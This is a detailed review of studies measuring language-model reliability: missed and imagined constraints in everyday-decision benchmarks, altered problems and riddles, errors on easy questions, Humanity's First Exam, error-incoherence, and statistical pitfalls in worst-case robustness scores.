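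For coffee, it makes sense to walk when the shop is near and drive when it is far, but the right answer for the car wash is always to drive. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car-wash score would stay below zero and hardly change with distance. Instead, in all seven models the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, and was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model.

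| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | First distance at which it drives for coffee | First distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's car-wash score of +4.9 means that it assigned "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to choose driving to the car wash at every distance. But it only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer for the car wash.

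A flat curve is a strict standard, though, because a model that fully accounted for the constraint might still favour driving more strongly at 50 kilometres than at 50 metres. Its curve would then slope while staying below zero. Similarly, when the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service the customer needed, the curves sloped together again, but five of the six models tested chose correctly at every price. The models also had to answer immediately, so the sweep doesn't show how they would have answered after working through the problem.

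### Which constraints models miss

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions. They gave it to 14 models, ten times per prompt, and had a language model grade the replies. The 142 main questions each contain one of five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
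| Presence: something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window isn't met | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence questions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered the car-wash question correctly in the sweep, got only 31.7% of them right. That supports the view that its correct car-wash answer came from a weak preference for walking. Accuracy also depended on how tempting the wrong answer was. On 19 scenarios with three levels of temptation, it rose from 70.0% at the strongest level to 84.3% at the weakest.

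HOB includes versions with the constraint removed, and average accuracy on them was only 73.9%. But these versions differ from the originals in too many ways to make good pairs. One removes the car's need for a wash but also replaces the planned road trip with a friend's birthday. When the researchers checked 100 pairs, only four met the standard they later adopted for minimal edits.

### One hundred matched pairs

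Their second benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 pairs that meet this standard. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words.

Five people judged each version to set the correct answer. A pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the better action in each version and the edit reversed their choice. Two other people checked that nothing else had changed. The researchers fixed each batch of questions before running any model on it, and registered their analysis plan in advance. Ten models then answered each question seven times by choosing between two options.

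| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 | 8 | 7 |
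| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | | |

Every model applied constraints that weren't there more often than it missed real ones, so the usual test overstated balanced accuracy for all ten, by 4 to 11 points. None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. The new order of the models is less certain. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, but its margin of error for S runs from 0.74 to 0.89, which includes the scores of all three models now above it.

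Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the human score of 0.867 is probably too high because the same ratings were also used to choose which pairs to keep. At least four in five raters agreed on each version of the pairs kept, so p_A could not fall below 80% or p_R rise above 20%, and the raters' S had to be at least 0.6. Ratings from a new group of people would give a fairer comparison.

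The models again did worst on presence constraints. Their average p_A was 73% on the 16 presence questions and at least 92% on each of the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time on presence questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed one, so some models could handle this kind of question by July 2026, when the researchers ran the test.

CORE-100's forced choice between two options may have helped models answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 80.6% right on HOB's presence questions, which allow free replies but are not the same questions as CORE-100's. A forced choice also rules out replies that a user might find more helpful, such as asking whether the car is already at the car wash.

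CORE-100 also leaves out disputed cases. For instance, the researchers dropped a question about whether a jeweller could replace a watch battery, because many can. This makes the answer key more reliable, but users often ask for advice where the constraint is uncertain. Selectivity also gives the two mistakes equal weight, even though someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, while someone who drives there for a gift card has only driven unnecessarily.

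### Prompts that seem to help

A prompt that makes a model more cautious can appear to fix its mistakes if nobody also tests the version of the question with the changed fact. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. The model was never right without instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result. Adding a role and details about the user raised this to 100%. Stating the task may well have drawn the model's attention to the car, but an instruction to always recommend driving would also have scored 100% on this question.

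Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved results on CORE-100, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.041 when it was told to break the goal into steps. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 31 points and lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The usual test would have shown almost no harm, because p_A barely changed.

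Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of HOB prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.044. Li and colleagues present this as a reason to score in pairs, but pairing can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 improved on HOB questions both with and without the constraint. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, reply format and scoring.

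Llama 4 Scout's results show the danger more clearly. Its overall HOB score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from questions where the constraint was absent. On questions with a real constraint, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

### A grader with the wrong notes

Evaluators often give the grading model notes on what each question is meant to test. These notes can cause serious grading errors if both versions of a minimal pair share them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose correct marks they already knew. It graded all 480 correctly when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply.

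They then added the same description of the constraint for both versions. GPT-5.4 still graded every reply correctly when the constraint applied. When the constraint was absent, it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong, even though it could see the answer key. An evaluator using these grades would conclude that the models almost always applied constraints that weren't there.

The notes were false for those questions, so the experiment shows the effect a careless set-up can have on grading, not how well GPT-5.4 grades in general. HOB's grader had a note saying when the constraint was absent, but two human graders still agreed with it on only 87% and 75% of replies to questions without the constraint, compared with at least 89% of other replies.

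### When the familiar method no longer works

Pairs can also test whether a model notices that a familiar method no longer applies. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this by changing the rules of 11 tasks, including chess, programming and arithmetic. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 comes after 8. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9.

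GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9. When asked to work step by step, it still got only 38.6% right in base 9, compared with 98.2% in base 10. It mostly understood the rule, since it could name the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. Familiarity explains the gap better than difficulty does, because GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8, which is no easier than base 9 but is more common in computing. GPT-4 could also adapt with help, since 16 worked examples raised its base-9 score to 88.4%.

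In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The simple version can be solved by the original method, while the hard one looks similar but needs a different method. One original problem has ten people at a round table and asks for the chance that three chosen at random are sitting in a row. Ten of the 120 possible groups are in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in a row, but now the person in the middle must be chosen second, which happens in a third of the possible orders. The answer is therefore 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave 1/12.

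| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

Huang and colleagues deliberately made the hard versions require more advanced maths, so the drop on them doesn't directly measure reliance on memorised methods. To look for the cause, they read 20 wrong answers to problems whose easier versions the model had solved. They estimated that sticking to the old problem or its method caused 40% of such errors by o1-mini and 25% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but they suggest that most of the drop had other causes.

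Showing models the original problem and its solution helped with many of the hard versions, but it also led them to copy the old method on others they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than five points.

Extra difficulty is a less likely explanation for the results in *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, and 57 pairs about images. In one problem, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The task is to work out when they meet, which is after about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

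OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original text problems and 29.9% on the changed ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Of the changed questions, 32 have no solution, and o1 identified them as unsolvable only 13.8% of the time. But these questions account for only a small part of the drop, since o1 got only about 34% of the other changed questions right.

The models might have treated the changes as typing errors and answered the original questions instead. To test this, Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and that they should take the wording literally. With this instruction, o1's score on the changed problems rose to 41.0%, so treating changes as errors may explain some of its mistakes. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the changed problems from 20.9% to 31.9% but lowered its score on the originals from 81.9% to 44.4%. Its average over both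 versions fell by 13 points.

An answer that fits only the original question doesn't prove that the model remembered that question. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tests models on altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and notes that such answers could come from a memorised solution, from patterns in widely used languages, or from both.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested newer models and people. They took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of the horse. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

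Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the changed ones, while 100 adults averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Over both kinds of question, the models were right 67.9% of the time and the people 65.8%, so neither group was much better at telling when a riddle had a trick. The models tended to look for tricks in the changed riddles, which had none, while the people tended to miss the tricks in the real ones.

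Memory seems to have contributed to the models' mistakes. Some models could complete a riddle almost word for word when given the first 40% of it. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the changed version.

A few real riddles also had a sensible literal answer, and some of the changed ones also had a sensible inventive one. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answers, but after seeing the replies they also accepted others that made sense. The models did worse on the changed riddles whether or not these other answers were accepted.

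None of the nine models used its reasoning mode, which might have helped with the riddles. On RoR-Bench, reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the changed text problems with reasoning and 26.8% without. But that model dates from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better.

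## Reliability on easy questions and on hard ones

Language models can solve problems that most experts can't and still miscount the mugs in a picture, so a model's success on hard questions doesn't show that it will get easy ones right. The inference is safer with people, since someone who can solve quadratic equations can almost certainly add two small numbers. Researchers call the models' uneven ability "jagged". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on AI and office work, which described a "jagged technological frontier", and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

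A model's failure on an easy question is more surprising when it can answer harder questions that require the same skill. Adding two 50-digit numbers involves dozens of the small sums that children learn, so a model that can do it should also be able to add 3,913 and 92. But a model that is good at proofs may still be bad at counting mugs in a picture, because proving a theorem doesn't involve looking at pictures.

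### Five tasks from easy to hard

The best-known early study of this problem is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and 12 models from BLOOM, an open project by scientists. Some were trained only to predict text, while others were also trained to follow instructions. Nine pairs of models differed only in this further training, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of size.

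Each model answered questions from five areas:

| Area | Task | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of times a digit is carried | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the given city is | 2,341 |
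| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings | 1,544 |
| Transforms | Edit or reformat information, such as a conference timetable | Length of the text and amount of editing | 730 |

The researchers put the five measures on one scale by running a study in which people attempted questions and judged how hard they were. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of people expected to fail, not the percentage who actually failed. Unscrambling "efe" into "fee" scores 18, and "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores 50.

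The researchers asked the models every question in 15 wordings, which they took from or based on textbooks, exams and websites. They set the temperature to 0 and collected about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer does not attempt the question, such as a refusal, an excuse or irrelevant text. In a second human study, people judged whether some of the models' answers were right.

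### Difficulty concordance, task avoidance and prompting stability

*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model succeeds on easy questions and fails on hard ones. It is perfect if the model answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Suppose one model gets the easier half of a test right and the harder half wrong, while another gets 60% of the easier half and 40% of the harder half. Both score 50%, but only the first is reliable on the easier questions.

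Concordance can also fall when a model improves. If the first model learned to solve some of the harder questions, its success would drop less sharply at the halfway point, and its concordance would be lower even though it had not become worse on any question. A fall in concordance therefore needs checking against accuracy on the easy questions.

*Task avoidance* matters because a wrong answer can mislead a user in a way that a refusal can't. Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model is twice as accurate, but it also gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Of the questions not answered correctly, the share answered wrongly rather than avoided rises from 29% to 88%. Zhou and colleagues call this share "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions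 on matters one knows nothing about.

*Prompting stability* is the chance that a model's result stays the same when the wording changes. To calculate it for correct answers, the researchers average the probability that a correct answer stays correct in another wording and the probability that an answer that isn't correct stays that way. They then rescale the average to run from 0 to 100. Of the two models that averaged 60% in the earlier rewording example, the one that always solved the same questions would score 100. The other, which had the same chance of success on every question, would score close to 0 because its result on one wording barely predicts its result on another.

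### No safe range

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly every model and task, so people's expectations were a useful guide on average. But Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy questions in which the models stopped making mistakes. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

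"Easiest" here means easiest within each area, and some areas had few easy questions. One locality question, which asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, scores 92 on the difficulty scale even though Toronto is far better known than most places in the test. Mistakes on the easiest locality questions may therefore be weak evidence about how models handle questions that people find simple. The evidence from short anagrams is stronger, since most people expect to solve those.

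Avoidance did not make up for the errors, because models with more training avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Part of the fall in avoidance is less worrying than it sounds, because the older models' "avoidant" answers were often nonsense. An attempted answer is some improvement on that, though users can spot nonsense more easily than a plausible mistake.

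Changing a question's wording affected results at every level of difficulty, and difficulty had little overall effect on how sensitive models were to wording. The models without further training were highly sensitive, even on addition, and could solve some easy questions only in particular wordings. Further training made models more stable, especially in the GPT family, but results still varied with wording on some easy and hard questions. Some wordings worked better than others on hard questions but worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it solved a hard problem could get more mistakes on easy ones.

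In the second human study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. These misjudgements were rare only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking an answer takes little knowledge. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better on the science questions.

None of the 32 models was a reasoning model or used tools such as a calculator. The study is good evidence that, up to 2023, making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not remove errors on easy questions, but it can't show whether that is still true.

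### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind tested much newer models in November 2026. Its benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, contains 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The prompts cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, reading signs and following simple rules. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. The variants change details such as names or layout, and may also change the correct answer.

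Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools. Their main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four prompts in a family four times. They estimate the chance of four correct attempts for each prompt in the usual way, from groups of four attempts, and multiply the four results.

The score is strict. Suppose a model answers three prompts correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six. Six attempts contain 15 possible groups of four, and only five of those leave out the mistake. The family therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, although the model was right 23 times out of 24.

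These are the results for the top five models and four others, in per cent:

| Model | Single attempt correct (pass@1) | At least one of four correct (pass@4) | All four correct (pass^4) | All 16 in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
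| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged only 85.8% on the family score. Much of that difference arises because getting all 16 right is harder than getting one right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts.

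Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the live leaderboard on the data-science site Kaggle still ranked the models in the same order four days after the launch.

### What the best model gets wrong

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely the reason leading models fail these tasks. Their evidence is that the top models got at least one of 16 answers right in nearly every family. This standard is easy to meet, because the estimate reaches 100% for a family once a model solves one of its four prompts on three of six attempts, even if it never solves the other three prompts.

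The results for single prompts suggest a different explanation for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it nearly always got a prompt right every time or wrong every time. It failed about 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time, and those prompts account for nearly all the families it lost. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, with a 31-point gap between the two measures. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right.

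Failing one prompt did not make a model much more likely to fail the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one prompt. Different models tended to fail the same prompt, which suggests that small changes in a question do not throw models off at random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined.

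A shared weak spot like that suggests that the variant was harder, and some variants do seem to add work. In one published family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter in every word in a picture, while a variant asks for the colour of the second consonant, so the model must also work out which letters are consonants. Reviewers checked the variants for ambiguity and faithfulness to the original task, but the people who set the human baseline were given only the seeds, so nobody measured whether the variants were equally easy for people.

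### Questions chosen because models failed them

The scores are not failure rates on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. Later, they dropped one variant from each family, usually the one that models had passed most often.

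Choosing questions that models fail exaggerates how often they fail in ordinary use, as did the search for the hardest template variants. This filter was milder than that search, because a single mistake in 20 attempts was enough for a seed to pass. A question that each model answered correctly 95% of the time would have had about a 64% chance of passing. But the researchers did not report how many candidate questions the models answered perfectly, so the benchmark's scores can't be converted into everyday failure rates.

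This kind of selection also makes the models used as filters look worse than they are, since some of their failures will have been bad luck, and that could exaggerate progress. The effect seems small for the OpenAI models, though. GPT-5.5, one of the filters, has a family score of 51.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a filter, has 54.2%. Both are far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, so most of Astra's improvement over them is probably real.

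Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private, which makes those 432 harder for developers to train on. It is also running a contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). If the winning questions go into later versions, those versions will also include questions chosen because models got them wrong.

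### How easy the questions are for people

Four people attempted each seed using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four solved its seed, and people answered the final seeds correctly 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on a single attempt, but their scores cover all 544 prompts, not just the seeds.

The human mistakes were mostly slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, but these count as errors just as a model's slips do. All four people were right on only 63% of the final seeds. If one person had an independent 90.8% chance of success on each prompt, they would get 16 out of 16 about 21% of the time. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because nobody asked the same person to answer a whole family repeatedly. The exam shows that models are not perfectly reliable,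 but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

The models' scores barely changed when the results were restricted to the 86 families whose seed everyone had solved, so difficulty for people doesn't explain the models' failures. The skills that people found hardest tended to be among the models' best, and the skills people found easiest tended to be among their worst.

### Mistakes with images

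About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting for 23%. Another 8% came from answering a familiar version of a question instead of the one in the prompt, as with the altered riddles in the previous section. The language model Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, assigning the same cause 84% of the time and putting the share of visual errors at 72%.

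More than half the prompts contain images, which explains part of the 73%, but wrong answers must still have been at least about twice as common on prompts with images as on those without. The figure mostly reflects the weaker models, because the top five produced only about 9% of all the wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 90.2% on the vision tasks and 88.9% on reasoning and language, so vision was no longer its weakest area.

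More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its family score from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. If a model has misread a picture, further reasoning may build on the mistake. The effect of reasoning effort also varied between models, and Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well overall at both settings.

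### Separating systematic from inconsistent error

Model A in the earlier examples always fails the same question in ten, while Model B has a 10% chance of failing any question. A measure from statistics can express the difference between their errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, divide a model's error into two parts:

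error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of the error, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the inconsistent part. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 if every error is systematic to 1 if every error is inconsistent.

The simplest version scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the error rate, 1 − p. Models A and B both have an error rate of 10%. Model A has a bias² of 1 and no variance on the question it always fails, and no error on the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 on every question, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

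For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use the probabilities that a model gives to the options:

error = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

Here y puts all the probability on the correct option, f is the model's set of probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over many attempts. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over attempts. The first term is the distance from the correct answer to the model's typical answer, and the second is how far single attempts are from that typical answer. This version also counts switching between two wrong options as inconsistency, which a record of successes and failures would miss.

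The name "hot mess" comes from a 2023 hypothesis by Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, that more intelligent beings behave less coherently. The team wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. Their main tests have known answers because bias can only be defined relative to a target. Making a systematic mistake on a science question is quite different from pursuing a wrong goal, so the results are better evidence about the reliability of answers than about how advanced AI is likely to fail.

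### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (very hard science questions), MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt changed from one attempt to the next, so the variance on those two tasks reflects different prompts as well as chance.

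The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took on the software tasks. Accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer, so length served as a rough measure of difficulty for the model. Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from inconsistent answers, rose with length for all the models and tasks. Total error rose too, so the answers also became less consistent in absolute terms.

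Difficulty explained only part of the incoherence. For each question, Hägele and colleagues compared the attempts on which a model reasoned for longer than its median with the shorter ones. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. Long reasoning may not be the cause, since a model may reason for longer when it has started with an unusual approach. When the researchers instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

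Model size affected errors differently on easy and hard questions. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about each one. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The systematic part of the error on these questions shrank faster than the inconsistent part.

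Error-incoherence can rise even when accuracy improves. Suppose a small model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time and a larger one 50% of the time. In the right-or-wrong version of the measure, error-incoherence on a single question equals the success rate, so it rises from 5% to 50% as the error rate falls from 95% to 50%. The smaller model is more consistent because it nearly always fails. This can't explain the rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning, because accuracy fell in that case.

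### Whether harder questions get less stable answers

| Study | What made a question hard | What changed between attempts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | People's expectation of failing it | The wording | Shares of correct, avoidant and incorrect answers |
| Kelly and colleagues | Not varied, since all the questions were meant to be easy | Chance and details of the question | Share of families with all 16 answers correct |
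| Hägele and colleagues | How long the model reasoned about it | Chance and, on some tests, the examples in the prompt | Inconsistent share of the error |

Two of the three studies seem to disagree about how stable answers are. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty had little effect on sensitivity to wording, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that answers were less consistent when models reasoned for longer. Humanity's First Exam has no hard questions, so it can't be used to resolve the disagreement.

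Both findings could be right, because stability doesn't have to fall steadily as questions get harder. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that one of two independent attempts is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). That is about 4% when p is 98%, 50% when p is 50%, and 10% when p is 5%. Answers to the hardest questions can therefore look stable because they are nearly always wrong. Many of the questions in the *Nature* study were much too hard for the models of the time, such as adding numbers with dozens of digits. Sorting questions by the length of a model's reasoning may instead pick out those it can sometimes solve, where results vary most.

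The two newer studies had similar results on easy questions. Larger Qwen3 models made more systematic errors on the easy part of MMLU, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed the same few prompts of Humanity's First Exam almost every time, while weaker models failed more erratically. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Asking again can therefore correct many of a weak model's mistakes on easy questions, but will correct few of those that the strongest models still make.

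## Statistical errors in comparing results across versions and difficulty levels

The way a study counts answers can make a model look less robust than it is or hide a real weakness. Several published results on rewording and difficulty are open to such errors, and simple calculations can show how much of each result they could explain.

### Worst-case scores fall as versions are added

Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering any wording of a question correctly, and its mistakes are independent. It will answer every wording correctly 90% of the time if there are five wordings, 82% of the time if there are ten, and only 67% of the time if there are 20. The model is equally reliable in each case, so a worst-case score, which requires a correct answer to every wording, means little unless the number of wordings is reported with it.

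In Thakur and colleagues' data, one randomly chosen rewording per problem changed the model's result on about 20% of problems. With five rewordings, at least one changed the result on 50% of problems, and with the full set the figure was 67%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that models give more distinct answers as researchers add up to five rewordings. That count could hardly fall, because an extra rewording can only add to the answers already counted.

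A large fall in worst-case accuracy can come from a small loss on each rewording. On GSM8K, Phi-4 fell from 93.4% on the original questions to 38.2% in the worst case, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. Each problem had about 20 rewordings on average, and the worst case counts a problem as correct only if the model answers every rewording correctly. Phi-4 would show the same fall if each rewording independently made it miss 4.4% of the questions it had answered correctly, because 0.956^20 is about 41%, and 41% of 93.4% is 38%. (Thakur and colleagues also give the average as 13 rewordings, which would raise the loss to 6.6%.) The true average loss is probably higher, since failures tend to cluster on certain questions, so the same number of failures affects fewer questions.

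The number of wordings could also explain part of the 40-point gap between Phi-4 and the median model in Faghih and colleagues' study. The median model got every wording right on 77.8% of questions, which had a median of seven wordings each, including the original. If its score had kept falling at the same rate over 20 rewordings, it would have dropped to about 50%, so the number of wordings could account for up to 28 points of the gap.

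Evaluators can correct this by comparing scores for the same number of versions, using the estimate given earlier for pass^k. Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 wordings of a question correctly. Its worst-case score on that question is zero, but it answers every wording correctly in 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five. Its estimated chance of getting five out of five is therefore 55%, which an evaluator can compare with the result of a study that used only five wordings.

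### Faulty rewordings accumulate

If 2.5% of rewordings change the meaning and each question has seven rewordings, about 16% of questions contain at least one faulty version (1 − 0.975^7). With 20 rewordings per question, this rises to about 40%. These figures assume the faults are spread at random. If they cluster in questions that are hard to reword, fewer questions are affected.

As estimated earlier, about 13% of the GSM8K questions in Faghih and colleagues' later study could have a faulty rewording. If the median model failed every faulty rewording, then with sound ones it would have got about 89% of questions right in every wording. Faulty rewordings could therefore explain at most 12 points of the 16-point gap between its ordinary accuracy and its score for getting every wording right, and probably fewer.

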